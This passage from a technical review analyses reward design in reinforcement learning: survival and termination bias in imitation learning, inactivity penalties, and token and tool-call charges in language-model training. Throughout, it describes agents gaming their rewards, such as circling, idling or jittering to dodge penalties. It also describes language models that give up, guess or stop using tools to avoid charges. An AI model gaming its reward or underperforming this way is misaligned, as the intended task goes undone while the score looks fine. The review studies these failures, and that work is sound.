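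| Reward per step | Possible signs | Value at q = 0.5 | Value at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − q) | positive only | +0.69 | +0.11 |
| log q | negative only | −0.69 | −2.30 |
| log q − log(1 − q) | either | 0 | −2.20 |

All three formulas implicitly give a reward of 0 after the episode ends, so the first gives the agent an incentive to keep going and the second gives it an incentive to stop, whatever the expert did.

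Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first problem with an expert who takes two steps to a goal. An agent could take the first step, go back, and then repeat the expert's route. The discriminator gives almost no reward for the backward step, but the agent collects the reward for the first step twice. With γ = 0.99 and the values of q that a fully trained discriminator would give, the detour has a return of about 2.44, compared with about 1.78 for the expert's route.

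The positive formula can also produce good results for the wrong reason, and a researcher who saw only the score might credit the discriminator. In one experiment, Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every action. The agent received +0.69 on every step and saw no demonstrations. It still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. The hopper's standard score includes a point for each step it stays upright, and episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so an agent could reach that score just by not falling over.

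The same formula failed in two tasks where a simulated robot arm had to finish quickly, by reaching a block or pushing it next to another. Even with 600 human demonstrations, the agent never learned to imitate the experts. When Kostrikov and colleagues corrected how the formula treated the ends of episodes, the agent learned quickly.

The third formula can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily tells the agent's clumsy actions from the expert's, so q is low and nearly every reward is negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. These rewards act like a step cost that is highest when the agent is least skilled, which is also when the wolf faced its worst odds.

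These biases can vary between programs that are supposed to implement the same method. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tiny tasks for detecting the biases. In each, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state and end the episode. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one task, so the agent should stay, and −1 in the other, so it should leave.

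In a test of three GAIL implementations, with 15 runs each, two matched the expert when staying was right but did worse than random behaviour when leaving was right. The third succeeded at leaving but failed at staying. Testing on only one of the tasks would have made a biased program look excellent. Running both is an easy way to check for this bias before trusting a learned reward in a task whose length can vary.

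Rewards learned from human comparisons have a similar ambiguity, because people's choices don't determine the sign of the rewards. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) sets the sign by hand. For a landing task, it makes every learned reward negative, because episodes there generally end in a successful landing. In a task where episodes usually end in a crash, negative rewards would encourage crashing.

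Kostrikov and colleagues correct this by also learning a reward for the terminal state. They treat a finished episode as continuing in a state marked "ended", which the discriminator scores like any other. If the experts finished early, being in that state resembles expert behavior and earns a high reward. If the experts kept going, it is unlike expert behavior and earns a low one. The learned value replaces the implicit zero, much as the value set by hand does in the last row of the table of shifted rewards.

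A weakness of the correction is that most of the expected reward may then come from the terminal state, according to *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), which calls the two biases "survival bias" and "termination bias". With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 0.69 per step, the discounted reward after the episode ends is about 68, while an eight-step route earns only about 5. The agent then has little reason to follow the expert's route rather than any other route that ends the episode.

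### Bonuses for staying alive

A bonus for every step creates the opposite problem to death-seeking. An agent that receives b per step, and would finish the task on step T for a prize of P, does better to hold out until the time limit H when

b × (H − T) > P

For a delivery robot that never falls, P is 1 and there are twelve steps between delivery and the limit, so any bonus above 1/12 (about 0.083) makes waiting better than delivering. With a bonus of 0.1, delivering returns 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and waiting returns 2.

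A walking machine can collect its bonus for staying upright by standing still, with less risk of falling. Suppose it earns 1 per step for staying upright and another 0.5 per step for walking, with a limit of 1,000 steps. Standing for all of them earns 1,000, so walking earns more only if the machine stays up for at least 667 steps. Early in training, a machine that falls after 100 steps of walking earns only 150, and it may settle into standing before it learns to walk well enough to earn more. The hopper that Pardo and colleagues trained without discounting settled into standing this way.

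An agent can get a survival bonus that nobody intended. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which agents played Atari games for learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to cross a ladder to fetch a key and finish the level, which ends the game. The learned reward also gave credit for reaching the top of the ladder, because good outcomes usually followed. The agent could earn that credit repeatedly, so it stayed on the top rung and never finished the level.

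Ending an episode can also act as a penalty when the designer hasn't set one. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) fine-tunes an existing policy while an expert watches and presses an emergency stop when necessary. When the learner treated each stop as a true ending, the policy learned to avoid stops above all else, even when the reward for avoiding them was always zero, because a stop cut off the other rewards it could have earned. The policy drifted away from its original behaviour, and its success rate collapsed. Treating each stop as a truncation and continuing to bootstrap fixed the problem.

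## What happens when only inaction is penalised?

A constant step cost can't make a robot answer requests during a fixed shift, because it takes the same amount from every policy. An inactivity penalty can, because the amount it takes depends on what the robot does during the shift. With a penalty of d for each inactive step,

new value = old value − d × N

where N is the expected number of inactive steps, each discounted if γ is below 1. Two policies with equally long episodes can have very different values of N.

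Return to the task that always lasts 200 steps, where finishing at step 50 returns −1 because of wear and idling returns 0. Now suppose each motionless step costs 0.03, and moving around costs nothing:

| Policy | Inactive steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Stay still throughout | 200 | −6 |
| Finish at step 50, then rest | 150 | −5.5 |
| Finish at step 50, then keep moving | 0 | −1 |
| Never start the task, but keep moving | 0 | 0 |

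The best policy is to wander for 200 steps without starting the task, although finishing the task immediately still gives a higher return than staying still, even if the robot rests afterwards. Wandering here is empty activity, which means behaviour that avoids the penalty without advancing the task. How well an inactivity penalty works therefore depends largely on how the designer detects inaction.

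### Four ways to detect inaction

Designers commonly judge whether a step is inactive by the action, the speed, the state or a measure of progress:

| Detector | A step is inactive when | Empty activity it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wait action | action = wait | Pushing against a wall, stepping left and right |
| Low speed | speed < v_min | Circling, driving back and forth |
| No change of state | new state = old state, or nearly so | Alternating between two states |
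| No progress in a window | g(now) − g(W steps ago) < ε | Anything that raises g without helping |

Here g is a measure of progress, such as the area a robot has mapped, and W is the window length. A progress detector is the hardest for the agent to exploit, but the designer has to know what counts as progress.

### Penalizing waits and rewarding speed

A wait action is the easiest form of inaction to detect. In *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (2021), Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues trained an agent to play Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses several rows of traffic. The agent loses 5 points for waiting in the starting row and 1 for waiting elsewhere. It loses 20 if a car hits it, which ends the episode, and earns 400 for reaching the far side. It also earns bonuses for reaching certain rows for the first time, and 1 point whenever it moves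 up a row, even one it has visited before.

With these rewards, the agent struggled for about 3,000 episodes and then began to learn. With only the 400 and the −20, it received some negative rewards early on and then no rewards, which Tasrin and colleagues interpret as a preference for taking no action. This version also removed every bonus for moving up, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty for waiting. Another agent got advice from a network that had learned from people's explanations of their moves. It reached the goal even with only those two rewards and kept reaching it after the advice stopped, so a penalty for waiting wasn't essential.

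The frog can avoid the penalty by stepping left and right, which is not penalised unless the frog leaves the screen. It can also earn 1 every two steps by moving up a row and back down. Tasrin and colleagues report neither loop. The frog would need 800 steps of moving up and down to match the reward for crossing, so a frog that has found the goal has little reason to keep doing this.

A designer can also reward movement instead of penalizing stillness. A bonus of b for each active step is the same as a penalty of b for each inactive step plus a bonus of b on every step. In a task that ends at a goal, the constant bonus gives the agent a reason to delay finishing.

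Xiong and Chen (2025), in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use such a bonus for a car-like robot that has to manoeuvre out of a narrow dead end. On each step they add |v| + |ω|, the robot's speed plus its turning rate, to discourage freezing, and v cos θ to reward driving towards the exit. The robot gains 500 for escaping, loses 100 for a collision and loses 500 for a crash. An episode lasts up to 500 steps.

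At a top speed of 1 and full steering lock, the robot's turning rate is tan(0.645)/0.21, or about 3.58. Driving in a tight circle then earns 4.58 per step, while the v cos θ term averages roughly zero. Over 500 steps, circling earns about 2,290. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the discounted return from the start is about 455 for circling and about 385 for driving straight out in 50 steps.

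These figures show a weakness in the reward, but Xiong and Chen report no circling. A real escape would also earn some reward for turning, and a narrow dead end may leave no room to circle. The robot did learn to escape, since Xiong and Chen made the dead ends harder once it succeeded in 60% of training episodes. They compared it with classical path planners, so the results don't show how it would have done without the movement bonus.

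In *Double Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Low Dimensional Sensing Mapless Navigation* (2023), de Moraes, Kich and colleagues trained a wheeled robot that always drives forward at 0.15 metres per second and chooses only how sharply to turn. They call the robot idle, even though it is still moving, if it has neither reached its target nor hit anything after 500 steps. The episode then ends with a reward of 0, compared with 200 for reaching the target and -20 for a collision.

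Despite its name, this rule is an ordinary time limit with no penalty. The robot can turn as sharply as possible and drive in a circle with a radius of 10 centimetres until the episode ends. Without discounting, circling earns more on average than trying to reach the target whenever fewer than 1 attempt in 11 succeeds. The trained robots reached the target in 89% to 100% of test runs across three simulated scenes. But every robot had the same idle rule, so the experiment compares two learning methods and doesn't test the effect of the rule.

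### Checking for change and progress

In the dungeon game NetHack, some actions don't advance the game's clock, such as walking into a wall or browsing a menu. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) subtracts 0.001 from the reward for each such action. An episode of the staircase task lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the penalties total at most 1, while reaching the stairs earns 100. The agent can still stay in one place without a penalty by repeatedly searching the same square, because searching advances the clock.

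*Syllabus* (2024) describes a harsher rule for the same game. The episode ends if the game clock hasn't advanced for 150 steps, and a single action that takes game time resets the count.

Physical robots need a more tolerant test, because two sensor readings are rarely identical. Yin, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *PUL-SLAM*, trained a robot to map unknown rooms with a laser scanner. Their program compares each scan x with the previous scan y by cosine similarity:

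similarity = (x · y) / (‖x‖ × ‖y‖)

If the similarity stays above 0.98 for ten steps in a row, the program treats the robot as stuck and ends the episode. This catches a robot whose wheels are spinning against an obstacle, which a speed sensor on the wheels would miss.

A second detector tracks the map. It ends the episode if, throughout a set window, the robot is trying to move but the mapped area grows more slowly than

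ε = 0.05 × (area of the environment) / (typical exploration time)

For a room of 45 square metres that normally takes 300 seconds to explore, ε is 0.0075 square metres per second, or 5% of the usual pace. Circling and moving back and forth between two places both fail this test because neither adds to the map.

Yin and colleagues needed these detectors because of how the robot is rewarded. It still receives 0.001 for a step that adds nothing to the map, but loses 0.1 for each metre it drives without mapping anything new. A robot wedged against an obstacle therefore scores better than one that drives around without extending the map.

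Yin and colleagues added both detectors to an earlier mapping system. Training became much steadier and runs became shorter, but the maps were incomplete. The team attributes the gaps to the earlier system's reward, although ending slow episodes early could also cause them. Because they didn't test the detectors separately, it's unclear which one helped.

A timeout penalty may not be enough to stop a robot from idling. In *Sight Over Site* (2025), an inspection robot often rotated in place until time ran out, despite this penalty. The designers added another penalty for staying within a small area for more than three steps in a row. Xiong and Chen's bonus would have rewarded this spinning, because it counts turning as movement.

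Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Dejavu*, combine several signals to detect a robot that idles near a promising position. The robot compares its camera view with what happened next in a similar past run, and loses

w × s_next × max(ε − p, 0) × s_stay

where w is a weight, s_next measures how well the new view matches the remembered one, p is the improvement in that match, and s_stay measures how similar the robot's last two views are. Suppose s_next is 0.9, ε is 0.05 and the robot makes no progress. If it stays perfectly still, s_stay is 1 and it loses 0.045w. If it trembles enough to lower s_stay to 0.98, it still loses 0.044w, so jitter barely helps.

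Wu and colleagues also tested the robot without the anti-idling term, and it performed worse.

The clearest test of a single penalty gave opposite results in two versions of a task. In *Dialogue Telemetry* (2026), an agent gathers information by asking questions and is penalised when the conversation stalls. The results are averages over 25 runs. When stalling had no other consequences, the penalty made agents explore too cautiously, and they did better on every measure without it. When stalling ended the episode, agents without the penalty failed to learn the task, although they could still observe the measure of stalling. A stall penalty can thus give an agent an early signal of an ending it would otherwise struggle to learn from, but can do harm when stalling is only a temporary setback.

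### Agents that look busy

An agent can avoid its task while acting on every step. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (2026), a trading agent offers to buy and sell at prices it sets, and its reward is the profit it realizes. Its reward didn't change for long periods, which suggests that it was avoiding trades. According to the paper, the agent probably set the gap between its buying and selling prices to discourage anyone from trading with it. A detector for wait actions would have missed this, since the agent was setting prices all along.

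Penalizing large inventories and low cash led to higher rewards. The paper suggests that this kept the agent from running out of money for later trades or holding stock it couldn't sell. The penalty made trading more worthwhile by preventing these problems, and did not target inactivity directly.

In a team, one agent can rely on the others to do the work. *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) measured the distance each warehouse robot travelled and the number of boxes it delivered. In one successful episode, a robot carried almost no boxes but collected the team's reward. Some robots trained by the same method also moved much less than robots trained by the paper's own method. A penalty for stillness would probably make a lazy robot move, but we would have to count the boxes it delivered to tell whether it had started to help.

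An inactivity penalty could also make a trading agent trade too often. Suppose a pointless trade costs 2 in fees, and each step without a trade brings a penalty of 3. Over 100 steps, an agent that trades every time loses 200, while one that never trades loses 300. This failure is only a prediction, and the nearest evidence comes from *TradeR* (2021), which compared an agent that could hold its shares with one that had to buy or sell. The agent that could hold kept shares for longer and sold them when it found a suitable price.

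Some designs penalize unproductive activity. *Adaptive Vision-Based Coverage Optimization in Mobile Wireless Sensor Networks* (2025) penalizes mobile sensors for using energy and for moves that fail to increase the area they cover. Staying still then carries the smallest penalty. This suits sensors that should stop once they are well placed, but a robot that avoids the stairs would go back to idling.

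Jitter alone doesn't show that an inactivity penalty caused it. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021) describes a skilled Pong agent that makes unnecessary up-and-down movements and a simulated car that keeps switching between changing lanes and changing speed. To attribute such behaviour to a penalty, a designer would need to train the same agent without it.

### When waiting is correct

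Frogger's penalties show how an agent can learn to move at the wrong moment. Suppose a safe gap in the traffic will open in three steps, but a frog that goes now will get hit with probability q. Write W for the reward it expects after getting past this car. In the starting row, waiting returns W − 15 and going now returns (1 − q)W − 20q. Going now is better when

q < 15/(W + 20)

In later rows, three waits cost only 3, so the 15 becomes 3. The highest risk worth taking to avoid the wait is then:

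| Expected reward after this car, W | Starting row | Later rows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 10% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| 500 | 2.9% | 0.6% |

Without the penalty or discounting, the frog would have no reason to take these risks. The penalty affects a beginner frog most, because it seldom gets far and so has little future reward to lose. In the starting row, such a frog should accept a nearly 50% chance of being hit to avoid waiting three times.

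In this game, a flaw in the detector gives the frog a safe way to wait for the gap, because it can sidestep without penalty. A stricter detector that required the frog to move up the screen every few steps would remove this option and push it into traffic.

A penalty can also prevent an agent from stopping when its work is done. In *Motion-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Object Localization* (2026), an agent adjusts a box around an object in an image and should stop once the box fits. One version of the reward discouraged the agent from slowing down. Its probability of stopping fell below 0.01, and the box jittered until the step limit. With a penalty for abrupt changes of direction instead, the stopping probability rose from 0.50 to 0.69 over 70 rounds of training. Neither version used an inactivity penalty, but the first shows how pressure to keep moving can prevent a necessary stop.

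Designers can exempt necessary waiting from a penalty if they know when it occurs. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Enhanced Decision-making of Crew Agents During Floor Construction Process* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) simulates building crews that often have to wait for a crane or another crew. A crew receives a small time penalty only when it has a target to reach. The policy that ranks the targets receives a separate penalty when its choices leave crews idle, so the penalty affects the decision that caused the delay.

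With this design, the crews finished a floor in about 30,000 steps, compared with 33,000 under a hand-written priority rule and 35,000 under a genetic algorithm, which searches for good plans by repeatedly varying and selecting them. They also spent fewer steps idle for lack of space. But the genetic algorithm was also set up to minimize idle steps, so its worse result is weak evidence about the value of penalizing idleness.

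Yang and colleagues could write the exemption because construction rules determine which crews have work available. Writing one for a car at a junction is harder, because judging whether to wait is part of what the car has to learn.

### Rewarding progress instead

If inactivity is so hard to define, a designer might prefer to reward progress. Suppose the delivery robot gains b for each step closer to the door and loses b for each step away from it. Over an episode, these rewards add up to

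b × (starting distance − final distance)

Jittering, circling and waiting all earn nothing, and the robot pays no penalty if it has to pause on the way.

This works if b is large enough. At the robot's 90% success rate, an attempt returns −0.1 + 7.6b on average, counting the step on which it falls as progress. But the robot can also walk three steps, stop just before the stairs, and collect 3b without risk. Attempting the delivery is better only when b is above 0.1/4.6, or about 0.022. With b = 0.02, an attempt returns 0.052 on average and stopping returns 0.06, so the robot makes some progress and then idles.

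The reward also has to penalise backward steps. Frogger's bonus for moving up a row has no matching deduction for moving down, so the frog can collect it repeatedly by going down and up again.

A robot may still waste some movement under a balanced progress reward. *Think before Go* (2026) trains a robot to find the place shown in a photograph, and notes that a reward for getting closer leaves it prone to short back-and-forth movements. The paper adds penalties for distance travelled and for doubling back. The robot could avoid both penalties by standing still, so the rewards for progress and success are needed to keep it moving.

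Penalties without rewards can produce complete inaction. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained only on a penalty for how they carried out a task had a success rate of zero in every run. The paper recommends keeping the reward for success and pairing each penalty with credit for doing what is required. Removing that credit made learning slower and less stable.

Progress rewards work best when the agent has a known goal and can approach it fairly directly. A robot in a dead end may first have to drive away from its target, so a reward based on straight-line distance would penalize the correct move. Yang and colleagues couldn't use the usual reward for approaching a target because their crews had no targets assigned in advance. A robot on call has the same problem between requests, when it has no target and is supposed to wait.

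## Do charges for turns and tokens affect language-model agents in the same way?

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. When designers train a model by reinforcement learning, they usually treat each attempt at a question as an episode and give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Many of these models write out long reasoning before they answer. Some also work in turns, calling a tool such as a search engine and reading the result before they continue. This takes time and computing power, so designers often subtract a charge from the reward for each token, turn or tool call.

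A token charge resembles an ordinary step cost but has nearly the opposite effect on idleness. The delivery robot can't end its episode by waiting, so waiting incurs all twenty step costs. A language model can end its episode at any point by answering, so it can make no attempt, write a guess or "I don't know" in a few tokens, and lose almost nothing. Idling therefore means failing early, and a larger charge makes this more attractive. A model hurrying to save tokens also skips checks or searches that might have corrected its work.

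When a charge applies only to tool calls, a model avoids it by answering from memory, just as the agent in the corridor avoided the penalty on moves by standing still.

### What an attempt has to earn

Suppose every attempt costs c per token. An attempt of N tokens that succeeds with probability p returns p − cN on average, and giving up at once returns about 0. The attempt is worthwhile only when

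p > cN

With c = 0.0001 and N = 4,000, attempting the problem is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 40%, so a model that solves it one time in three gets a higher expected reward by giving up.

If the designer charges for tokens only when the answer is correct, a wrong attempt returns 0 however long it is, and the average return is p(1 − cN). This is positive whenever cN is below 1, so at this rate any attempt shorter than 10,000 tokens has a higher average return than giving up, however unlikely it is to succeed.

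The choice matters most for hard problems, which take more tokens and succeed less often. In a pool of 3,000 problems described in *The Halt Vector* (2026), correct answers averaged about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones. With c = 0.0001, an attempt needs the following chance of success:

| What the designer charges | Alternative to an attempt | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
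| Every attempt | Give up | 23% | 74% |
| Every attempt | Guess, right 10% of the time | 33% | 84% |
| Correct answers only | Give up | any | any |
| Correct answers only | Guess, right 10% of the time | 13% | 38% |

A charge on every attempt should make a model abandon hard problems first. Exempting wrong answers from the charge removes this reason to give up, but a quick guess can still earn more reward on average than a long attempt if the guess is sometimes right.

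Exempting wrong answers from the charge also changes when a check is worthwhile. Suppose a model has used 4,000 tokens and could use another 1,000 to check its answer, which would reduce the net reward for a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.5. If every attempt is charged, the check has to raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points, regardless of the starting chance. If only correct answers are charged, a model with a 20% chance needs to reach 24%, because 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.2 × 0.6, while a model with an 80% chance needs to reach 96%. Charging only correct answers therefore avoids discouraging long attempts at hard problems, but it discourages checking on problems the model mostly gets right.

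### Why a tiny charge can take over training

These thresholds assume that training maximizes the average reward. Many language models learn by group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which does something slightly different. The model makes a group of attempts at the same question, and each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

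Training then makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. For example, if c = 0.0001, two wrong attempts of 3,000 and 5,000 tokens get rewards of −0.3 and −0.5. The average is −0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so their advantages are +1 and −1. A charge a hundred times smaller would give the same advantages.

When the attempts in a group all fail or all succeed, the size of the charge cancels out, and the model learns only to use fewer tokens. If they all succeed, it learns this even if using fewer tokens makes the next answer less reliable. *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) describes the same problem for tool calls, where a correct attempt can get a negative advantage merely because it used more calls than the others.

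All-correct groups are common on easy problems. A model that succeeds 95% of the time will get all 16 attempts right in 44% of its groups, while one that succeeds 20% of the time will get all 16 wrong in only 2.8%. Much of the pressure therefore remains when only correct answers are charged.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, compared 11 reward functions on Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. They trained it on mathematics for 1,200 steps with groups of 16. One reward function subtracted 0.3 × (reasoning tokens / 8,192) from every attempt, so an attempt of the maximum training length lost 0.3. The model's accuracy and average length changed as follows:

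| Test | Before training | Step 400 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8%, 5,553 tokens | 86.8%, 3,279 tokens | 68.0%, 561 tokens |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0%, 13,298 tokens | 30.0%, 11,643 tokens | 0.0%, 1,810 tokens |

AIME is a much harder competition, and its 2025 test has only 30 questions. The charge had produced a large saving with little or no loss by step 400, but it had ruined the model by step 1,200.

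The threshold explains the AIME result fairly well. At this rate, the charge for 13,298 tokens would be 0.49, which is more than the expected reward from a 30% chance of success. The threshold doesn't explain the MATH-500 result. Applying the charge to the figures in the table gives an average reward of about 0.69 before training, 0.75 at step 400 and 0.66 at step 1,200. The model therefore ended with a lower average reward than it had before training, so the very short answers were a learning trap on these problems. Dividing by the standard deviation is a plausible cause, because it lets small differences in length count as much as the difference between right and wrong answers.

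Lee and colleagues also trained two runs in which length affected the reward only for correct answers. One collapsed to 59.6% on MATH-500, with 591 tokens. The other, which they class as stable, kept 84.4% with 2,255 tokens, but fell from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench, a harder set.

They conclude that penalizing the length of wrong answers is the main cause of collapse. All eight of their methods that continuously applied such a penalty collapsed, compared with one of the other six. The pattern is striking, but most settings had a single run, and the two correct-only runs show how much one run can differ from another. For several of the eight, the printed formula also penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, which is the opposite of what they assume in their explanation. The uniform charge in the table is clearer evidence.

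### Savings with and without a loss of accuracy

Other studies have also found losses, mostly smaller. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a continuous length penalty on an agent that judges program code cut the median response from 17,200 tokens to 12,900 and the median number of turns from 10 to 7. The agent's success rate fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. In *The Halt Vector*, a plain length penalty reduced token use by only 5.9% on a set of competition problems and lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

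The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more complete collapse in a model that suggests search queries. Under a fixed penalty, the model eventually stopped reasoning before it had learned to make good suggestions without reasoning. The report also points out that a target length is no better, because a model can reach it by repeating itself.

A reward for short answers can eventually lengthen them. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) rewarded Qwen3-4B for brevity on both correct and incorrect answers. At first the answers got shorter without losing accuracy. Later the average length rose again, mainly because wrong answers got longer. The paper conjectures that continued training had damaged the model's ability to carry a solution through, which would make the lengthening a training failure rather than behaviour the reward favoured.

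*DLER* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, is good evidence on the other side. It cut output length by over 70% and was more accurate than all the earlier methods it compared. It used truncation, which cuts an answer off at a limit and adds no charge for the tokens before it. An attempt can then never return less than giving up, so the cN threshold doesn't arise. *DLER* attributes the losses in earlier work to poor optimization rather than crude penalties, and one of its changes was to normalize rewards over a whole training batch instead of within each group. That fits the arithmetic of the two wrong attempts, although *DLER* changed several other things too.

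*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a model for scientific work, applies its length penalty only to correct answers, and only on questions where enough of the attempts succeed. The penalty made its outputs substantially shorter and left its reward during training about the same. *FrogNano* (2026) also penalizes length only in successful attempts. Its coding agent can use up to N tokens without penalty, and a longer successful run of n tokens in total earns 1 − α ln(n/N), where α sets the strength of the penalty. Doubling the length of a run from N to 2N lowers its reward by 0.69α, and so does doubling it again to 4N, so each extra token lowers the reward less in a long run than in a short one.

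A model can shorten its reasoning more without losing accuracy when it finds the problems easier. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math word problems. The larger model could still answer correctly after its reasoning had shrunk by 90%, while the smaller one shortened its output much less. According to the paper, accuracy drops sharply once answers become shorter than the model needs.

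Lee and colleagues split their results by difficulty for a method of their own, called ACOER. It gives a bonus for brevity only to correct answers and reduces the bonus when accuracy falls. On MATH-500 as a whole, it used 62% fewer tokens and scored 88.4%, compared with 88.8% before training:

| Difficulty level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 97.7% | 97.7% | 78.6% |
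| 2 | 95.6% | 96.7% | 74.1% |
| 3 | 91.4% | 92.4% | 63.9% |
| 4 | 89.8% | 90.6% | 65.8% |
| 5 (hardest) | 78.4% | 74.6% | 52.6% |

The average does not show a loss on the hardest problems, where the arithmetic implies there should be one. But the differences are small enough to be noise, and the same model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 30.0% to 36.7%, a gain of two questions.

Some designers penalize only answers that run too long. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0, but gives an overlong answer a timeout penalty of −1 because about 10% of outputs in preliminary experiments were excessively repetitive. Leaving aside the paper's other length term, an attempt that succeeds with probability p and overruns with probability s has an expected reward of p − s. A model with a 30% chance of success and a 40% chance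 of overrunning would therefore average −0.1, and would do better to guess briefly, since even a wrong guess scores 0.

Answers can also get shorter without a charge. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, training for accuracy alone cut tokens on MATH-500 by 26% without reducing accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses shrank to almost nothing under plain GRPO because terse answers were enough to earn the reward. To isolate the effect of a charge, a study needs a comparison run with the same training but no charge.

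### Charging for tool calls

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, charge for tool calls by multiplying the reward for a correct answer by a factor that falls with each call. In their version for PPO, the factor after m calls is

cos(mπ / (2m + C))

where C is the maximum number of calls. For a search engine with C = 4, a correct answer is worth 1 without a search, 0.87 after one and 0.71 after two. A wrong answer is worth 0 in every case. If the model is right 50% of the time from memory, one search is worthwhile only if it raises this to about 58%. If it is right 5% of the time, 6% is enough. They also tried adding the two rewards together, and the model then earned more by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

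Their GRPO version measures each attempt against the fewest calls that produced a correct answer to the same question. They compared both versions with models trained on correctness alone, using two sets of factual questions:

| Model size and method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, PPO | 40.3% → 35.5%, 1.74 → 1.01 calls | 27.9% → 26.0%, 1.72 → 1.03 calls |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 40.4% → 44.4%, 1.43 → 1.01 calls | 31.2% → 36.5%, 1.80 → 1.39 calls |
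| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 44.9% → 44.6%, 3.28 → 1.04 calls | 38.0% → 38.3%, 3.74 → 1.46 calls |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 39.9% → 44.4%, 1.70 → 0.99 calls | 34.1% → 36.6%, 2.11 → 1.01 calls |

Only the smaller model trained with PPO lost much accuracy. Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to search only when necessary, so the new prompt may explain part of the difference. In mathematics, where the tool runs code, accuracy on two AIME tests either stayed the same or fell by 3.3 points (one question on a 30-question test), with 50% to 67% fewer calls.

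*ToolSciVer* (2026), which checks scientific claims against figures and tables, isolates the same kind of efficiency term more carefully by keeping the other rewards fixed. Adding the term reduced calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and halved response length. Accuracy rose by 4.24 points on one test and 5.14 on the other.

The same reward can also eliminate tool use. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Wang and colleagues' method on three sizes of a newer model, Qwen3.5. The 27-billion-parameter version fell to 0.01 calls per attempt after step 300, but the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions didn't collapse. Ye and colleagues attribute the collapse to the method's moving reference point, which becomes stricter as the model finds correct answers with fewer calls. Once no attempt includes a call, the charge no longer distinguishes between attempts, and the model has no successful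 searches to learn from. A larger model can probably answer more training questions from memory, which may be why only the largest one collapsed, but each size was run only once.

At a checkpoint from before the collapse, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 52.1% with 5.57 calls on GAIA, a set of 165 long tasks that require several tools. Before training, it had scored 51.3% with 10.66 calls. A designer who stopped at that checkpoint would have seen the number of calls fall by about half with no drop in score.

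Ye and colleagues' own method fixes a budget of calls for each task before training. It also penalizes the model for evidence it never gathered, so the model doesn't simply benefit from skipping a search. Models of all three sizes kept making calls. At the low-effort setting, the largest model scored 57.4% on GAIA with 5.20 calls, and the middle-sized model scored 39.8% with 3.42 calls. Before training, the middle-sized model had scored 40.2% with 8.26 calls. Ye and colleagues compared their method with the untrained model and other efficiency methods but didn't train a version on correctness alone, so the gains in accuracy may come from the extra training rather than the charge.

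Much of the saving at the middle size was a real improvement, because it came from giving up early on attempts that were going to fail anyway. The untrained model hit its limit of 20 calls in 15.6% of attempts, nearly always with a wrong answer, and the trained one did so in 1.4%. This drop accounts for 58.5% of the saved calls.

Scores fell more on questions where agents made fewer unnecessary calls. On 2Wiki, where a typical question needs two linked facts, the middle-sized model's score fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at the low-effort setting. With Wang and colleagues' reward, the smallest model's score fell from 66.0% to 52.0% as its average number of calls dropped from 3.09 to 1.51. GAIA tasks are harder, but agents made more unnecessary calls on them that could be removed. The prediction that charges do the most damage on hard problems therefore needs a qualification for tool calls, because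 the damage depends on how many of the calls are needed for the answer.

Fang and Sun's AdaTIR charges for calls only on correct answers, and only when more than a fifth of the attempts at a question succeed. It also limits how far the charge can change an attempt's advantage. Compared with the same kind of training without a charge, a model with 7 billion parameters changed as follows:

| Test | Accuracy | Calls per question |
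|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (easy) | 91.0% → 92.8% | 0.83 → 0.02 |
| AMC 2023 | 74.7% → 72.3% | 1.44 → 1.02 |
| AIME 2024 (hard) | 33.8% → 37.1% | 2.02 → 1.45 |
| AIME 2025 (hard) | 27.1% → 27.3% | 2.01 → 1.57 |

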